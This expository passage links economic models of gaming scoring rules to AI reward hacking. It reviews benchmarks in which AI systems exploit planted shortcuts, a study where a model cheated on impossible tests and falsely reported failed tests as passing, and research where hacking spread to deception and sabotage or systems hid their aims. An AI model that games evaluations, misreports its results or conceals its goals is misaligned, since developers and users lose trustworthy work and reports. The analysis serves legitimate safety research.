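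The method assumes that insurers face the same payments and basic costs, that the available records capture every relevant difference between their customers, and that similar people can be found at each insurer being compared. It also assumes that any remaining difference in diagnoses is due to gaming, which may be the most doubtful assumption. An insurer that pays for thorough check-ups will discover more real illness than one that doesn't, and the method would rank it as a likely upcoder. An auditor who read the medical files could distinguish real illness from upcoding, so the ranking is better suited to choosing which insurers to audit than to deciding which ones to punish.

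### Do people really make the best response?

Most of the theory assumes that people respond to the rule and know exactly what it is. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, this predicts that nobody will score between 60 and 70 and that 100 people will score exactly 70. Patterns like this can occur when whoever sets the score knows the pass mark, for example when teachers mark their own school's exams. They are much less likely when people have to guess the mark or can't control their score precisely.

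Meena Jagadeesan, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt argued in 2021 that such sudden jumps often don't appear in real data, and that rules designed for perfectly rational people are fragile. In their model of *noisy response*, each person makes the best response to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Because people make different errors, the gap and the spike average out to a gentle hump.

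A small calculation shows how this changes the design. As before, the 300 applicants who start at 70 or above are skilled, and anyone will fake up to 10 points to pass. Now suppose a third of applicants know the pass mark, a third think it is 4 points lower than it is, and a third think it is 4 points higher. The errors have nothing to do with skill. The company's mistakes are then:

| Pass mark | Unskilled applicants accepted | Skilled applicants rejected | Total mistakes |
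|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| 76 | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| 80 | 0 | 47 | 47 |

A mark of 80 was perfect when everyone knew it, but when not everyone knows it, it rejects 47 skilled applicants, most of whom thought they had done enough. The best mark is now 76, so skilled applicants also have to fake fewer points. Jagadeesan and colleagues likewise found that the best rule under noisy response places a lighter burden on qualified people than the best one under perfect response.

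The Kenyan phone experiment offers some support for including a different kind of noise, unexplained variation in how easily people could change their behaviour. When Björkegren and colleagues left it out, their model predicted the published rules' performance no better than assuming that nobody would respond. With too much noise, it did worse. This makes sense because a designer can subtract inflation that is the same for everyone, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. The harm comes from differences in inflation between people, which the designer can mistake for differences in the target.

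Best response is still a reasonable first guess about which way people will move, even though their behaviour is noisy. Participants who saw the formula mostly moved in the direction it rewarded. The model also correctly predicted which kind of rule would do better, but not by how much. Such models are therefore probably more useful to a designer for comparing rules than for setting an exact pass mark.

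Of these studies, only the phone experiment estimated an adaptation model that could predict how people would respond to a new rule. It varied the payments at random, estimated a cost for each behaviour, and then tested its predictions on rules participants hadn't faced. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave participants the costs, so their study shows how people choose but not what real actions cost. Chang and colleagues assumed a model and used it to rank insurers. The school and laundry studies showed that scores rose and also measured the target or something close to it. But they didn't estimate what teachers' and workers' actions cost them, so they can't be used to predict what would have happened if the prizes had been twice as large.

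No study here measures both how much effort people's actions take and how those actions affect the target. A school trial could do so by randomly varying what teachers earn for attendance, for exam preparation and for exam results, and by giving every pupil an exam with no reward attached. Researchers would then see how readily teachers do each thing and whether it helps pupils learn.

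## Does the analysis carry over to AI systems trained against a score?

Researchers can run an AI system on the same task hundreds of times, change one condition and check the work against a hidden test, which they can rarely do with teachers or borrowers. Many of these systems have also learned from a score through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes *reward hacking* as getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. For example, a coding system may make up the result of a check it was supposed to run.

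### The multitask model applied to training

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, with the developer as the designer and the AI system as the agent. The system's work has several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the score covers only some of them. The system has a fixed amount of effort, in practice computation, to divide among these qualities. Effort eᵢ on quality *i* produces gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns.

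The developer values quality *i* at wᵢ, and the score rewards it at rᵢ. A share λ of the system's behaviour follows the score, and the rest follows what the developer really wants. The system therefore acts as if a unit of quality *i* were worth

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the score covers it

(1 − λ)wᵢ if the score leaves it out.

Dividing this by wᵢ gives the *distortion index*, Dᵢ. The main proposition applies when λ is between 0 and 1 and the score leaves out at least one quality. Under these conditions, the system never puts more effort into a missing quality than the developer would choose, and puts in strictly less if every quality gets some effort. The total value of the work is then lower than it could have been.

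Take two qualities that the developer values equally, at 1 each. The score covers only the first and gives it a reward weight of 1. Half of the system's behaviour follows the score, quality is the square root of effort, and the budget is 1. The system then maximises

√e₁ + 0.5√e₂, where e₁ + e₂ = 1.

The score is highest when √e₂ is half of √e₁, so the first quality gets 0.8 of the effort and the second gets 0.2. The developer would have chosen 0.5 each. The total value of the work is √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342, compared with 1.414 for an even split.

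The indices here are 1 and 0.5. A developer who can measure how the score responds to each quality can estimate the indices before releasing the system. For instance, if raters prefer agreeable answers more than the developer does, the model predicts that the system will flatter. Wang and Huang say that a scored quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. But with a fixed budget, only the ratios between the indices matter. If the reward weight in the example drops to 0.5, the first index drops to 0.75, yet the first quality still gets 69% of the effort because the other index is only 0.5.

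### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang call reward hacking a "structural inevitability" and intend their axioms to be ones no alignment researcher could deny. But the proof also requires each quality to have its own separate effort, which isn't one of the axioms. In the classroom example, studying was worthwhile because the same hour raised two scores. Similarly, effort that raises an incomplete score can also improve a quality the score leaves out.

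Suppose the score covers the clarity of a system's answers but not their accuracy. A unit of effort spent working out the problem adds 1 to the raw progress on both, while a unit spent polishing the wording adds 1.2 to clarity alone. The square roots, the budget and the weights of 1 and 0.5 are as before. If the system spends everything on working out the problem, moving a little effort to polishing gains 0.2 of clarity per unit and loses 1 of accuracy, which has half the weight. The system therefore does no polishing, which is what the developer wants, so the distortion is zero.

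Polishing is attractive only if each unit adds more than 1.5 to clarity. If each unit adds 3, the system spends five sixths of its effort on polishing, but the developer would want it to spend half.

The paper replies briefly to this kind of objection, saying that shared effort "attenuates but does not eliminate" the distortion, which persists as long as some unscored quality is imperfectly correlated with all the scored ones. The example shows that this claim is too strong. Clarity and accuracy are imperfectly correlated in it, because polishing raises one without the other, but there is still no distortion. Distortion depends on whether the system can raise the score alone with little enough effort.

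According to the paper's section on complementarity, covering more qualities and making the system care more about the developer's aims each make the other more valuable. In the two-quality example, however, each makes the other less valuable. Scoring the second quality as well adds 0.073 to the total value if half of the system's behaviour follows the score, but only 0.002 if a tenth does.

Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse without limit as systems get more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that someone would have to check. Ten tools require 55 checks, one for each tool and one for each of the 45 pairs, while 100 tools require 5,050. An evaluation with five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks needed for ten tools and 10% of those needed for 100.

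Lower coverage doesn't always increase the loss, though. With many equally valued qualities and a reward weight of 1 on each scored one, the loss peaks at about 6% when the score covers a third of them. It falls to 3.5% when the score covers a tenth, because a system scored on very little mostly follows the developer's aims. If the total reward instead stays the same as the score covers fewer qualities, the loss keeps growing and reaches about 45% when the score covers a tenth.

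### Making honest work harder

If the theory applies to AI systems, they should hack more when honest work is harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. The researchers planted shortcuts in each puzzle and automatically recorded whether a system used one. Five systems (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) attempted each puzzle ten times at each of five levels of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, went from three disks, which take at least 7 moves, to seven, which take at least 127. In most combinations of system and puzzle, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty.

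Thaman found the same pattern in longer tasks, such as processing data and searching through logs. The hard versions of the tasks offered the same shortcuts as the standard ones, but successful honest solutions took a median of 23 commands instead of 12. Hacking rates rose for all 13 systems, including these five:

| System | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
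| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself, but the pattern across all 13 systems is unlikely to be chance. The pattern matches the direction the theory predicts, but the simplest models also predict that an agent switches entirely to gaming once gaming takes less effort than honest work. The hard tasks required roughly twice as much honest work, yet about 80% of o3's runs on them still contained no detected hack. These tasks also had tighter time limits and extra hidden checks, so the results don't isolate the effect of the additional work.

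Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, varied the difficulty in another way. They asked seven AI systems to build prediction formulas from tables of data and improve their scores on a public test. Each task had a planted shortcut that raised the public score but not the score on a hidden test. According to two AI judges, 57.1% of runs ended in reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. (Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.)

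Real patterns are easier to find with more data, and the overall hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. In one of the three tasks, the rate did not fall. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was still the easiest way to get a high score in that task, but they did not test this explanation.

The 57.1% rate depends on a broad definition of hacking. In the task with the highest rate, 82.5%, many rows came from the same source, such as a single user, and a system could predict a row from the average of that user's other rows. This helps only if the formula will be used on the same people again, and the people in the hidden test were all new. In half of the runs, the instructions gave no warning about this. The judges also counted a run as hacking if ordinary optimisation had produced a formula that failed on the hidden test, so the rate does not measure deliberate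 cheating.

### Making shortcuts harder

Roth and colleagues also kept the puzzle the same and made the shortcut harder. They hid the answer to a Wordle game at six levels of difficulty, with 30 runs for each system at each level. Hacking became steadily less common as the answer became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked in every run at the easiest level and in none at the other five.

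At the easiest level, however, the instructions told the systems where the answer was. The sudden drop for Qwen and Kimi may therefore have come more from a difference in the information they had, or in what they treated as allowed, than from the effort of finding the answer.

Thaman compared ordinary test conditions with a version that restricted access to files and protected the evaluation from tampering. Hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The systems could evidently do most of the tasks without the shortcuts. Like the result on audits, this is encouraging for developers, because closing off shortcuts need not make the system less useful. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as more capable systems find subtler shortcuts.

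### When the prices stay the same

In the puzzle experiments, every system hacked less when the prompt told it to follow the rules, and less still when the prompt explicitly forbade hacking, but hacking never disappeared. A system that acted only to raise its score would have ignored these instructions, because they change neither the score nor the difficulty of any action.

The effect was smaller in the data tasks of Prasad and colleagues, where a rule against shortcuts reduced the average hacking rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Results varied widely between models, with GPT-5.4's rate falling by 24.4 percentage points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rising by 8.3. Asking systems to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

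Some systems may not have thought the rule covered the shortcuts. Another AI judge examined the runs that both earlier judges had classed as hacking, and found that six of the seven systems usually showed some awareness of the shortcut. But DeepSeek V4 Pro explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in only 1.1% of these runs, compared with 34.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Changing an AI system's internal state can also change its behaviour, even when the task, the prompt and the available actions stay the same. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and used the difference in the systems' internal activity to identify a "going badly" state. None of the stories involved hacking. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task that nobody could complete honestly, because its tests contradicted one another.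 The system normally cheated in 97% of runs, but in 39% when the researchers moderately weakened the "going badly" state. On a second task, strengthening the state raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

At the moderate setting, the system still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass, but kept trying honest solutions for longer. Reducing the state further eliminated cheating, but for a worse reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the system repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. The link between the state and cheating also varies between systems. In GPT-OSS-20B, the state was about as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Still, the Qwen result is good evidence that a list of actions and their costs isn't enough to predict what a system will do.

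### Training selects behaviour

Wang and Huang require only that a system behave as if it were dividing its effort to maximise something, a common approach in economics. But training can produce this behaviour in a system that doesn't weigh costs and benefits, and whether a system weighs them affects what it does in new situations.

An applicant who has never padded her record can still work out that padding would help, but reinforcement learning strengthens only what a system actually does. Suppose a shortcut always scores 1 and honest attempts score 0.6 on average. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts by 1/0.6. A system that starts by taking the shortcut in 1% of attempts will take it in half of them after nine rounds. If honest attempts score 0.9, this takes about 44 rounds. Harder tasks therefore lead to more hacking, as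 they do with agents who compare their options, even though the system makes no such comparison.

Training can't reinforce a shortcut that the system never tries, however well the shortcut would score. If the system would try it once in 10,000 attempts on average, and training lasts for 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the shortcut never comes up.

AI systems can also discover shortcuts after training. When Roth and colleagues let three systems play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones, the systems often took several games to find the shortcut. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again. They were not trained between games, so they were learning from their own recent experience, more as a person would. In Thaman's tests, systems with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their hacks, often by saying that the shortcut would save time.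 Such systems sometimes seem to compare how much time or effort their options would take, although their written reasoning may not reflect what determined their behaviour.

The same training can also produce systems with different aims. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three kinds of system that could all earn the highest possible score in training. The first aims for reward itself. The second has a longer-term aim, and scores well so that developers will keep and use it. The third has a set of habits that happened to score well, such as trying to pass whatever tests are present.

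Three kinds of AI system may behave identically during training and differently afterwards. If a developer credibly offers a high reward for doing something harmful, a system that seeks a high score should take the offer. A system that is hiding its aims may refuse, to avoid giving itself away, and a system that acts from habit may have no habit that applies. A model based on best responses to the score describes the first kind well, but it could be badly wrong about the other two.

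The post also gives a reason to expect the first kind. Habits suited to one task help little with a new one, so training on many tasks favours more general aims, such as seeking reward. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about how reward-seeking emerges, adds that a system that explicitly reasons about reward may be more likely to explore strategies that earn it. If these arguments hold, the economic analysis may fit systems better as their training becomes more varied.

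The experiments on task difficulty don't settle this, because they tested finished systems and didn't vary the score used in training. Thaman comes closest by comparing two systems built on the same base, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero, whose later training was dominated by reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for V3. This suggests that training against a score encourages hacking, but the rest of the two systems' later training also differed. To test Wang and Huang's prediction directly, researchers would need to train copies of one system on scores that cover different qualities, then measure the qualities each score left out.

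### When training changes the aims

In most of the economic models, a rule changes what people do but not what they want. The applicant who pads her record still wants the same job. Training adjusts the system itself, so it can change both. Thaman describes 2025 research at Anthropic in which a system learned to hack coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved more widely in some tests, including through deception and sabotage. Other researchers trained systems on low-stakes hacks and found that the systems also hacked in new situations and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones.

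In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) review this research and suggest that a system can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. The damage from a shortcut then extends beyond the task where the system learned it. If successful hacks raise the share of behaviour that follows the score from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example with two qualities, the unscored quality's share of the effort falls from 20% to about 4%. The total value falls from 1.342 to 1.177, although the scoring rule and the difficulty of the work are unchanged. Wang and Huang's main model leaves out this effect because it treats the share of behaviour that follows the score as fixed.

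### Developers also respond to scores

The economic analysis may apply more directly to the companies that build AI systems, because the companies do choose where to spend limited resources. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who want their systems to do well on public tests. It proves that a fixed, published set of tests that leaves out some abilities can't guarantee the best result for society. Its remedy is to choose the tests at random and keep them private until the developer has finished the system.

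Suppose each of four abilities is worth the square root of the effort a developer puts into it. If a public test covers two of them, a developer with one unit of effort puts half into each, for a total value of 1.414. If the developer thinks a single hidden test is equally likely to cover any of the four, it puts a quarter into each, for a total value of 2. This works even if the evaluator can test only two of the abilities, as long as the developer doesn't know which two.

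As with Bentham's plan for civil service exams, the benefit depends on what people expect. Developers who see the results of many rounds learn which abilities the tests cover and begin to neglect the others, so the evaluator has to keep adding new abilities to the tests. Truong and colleagues also assume that developers genuinely improve whatever the tests measure. Their remedy therefore addresses neglected abilities, and systems that hack the tests would require a different one.
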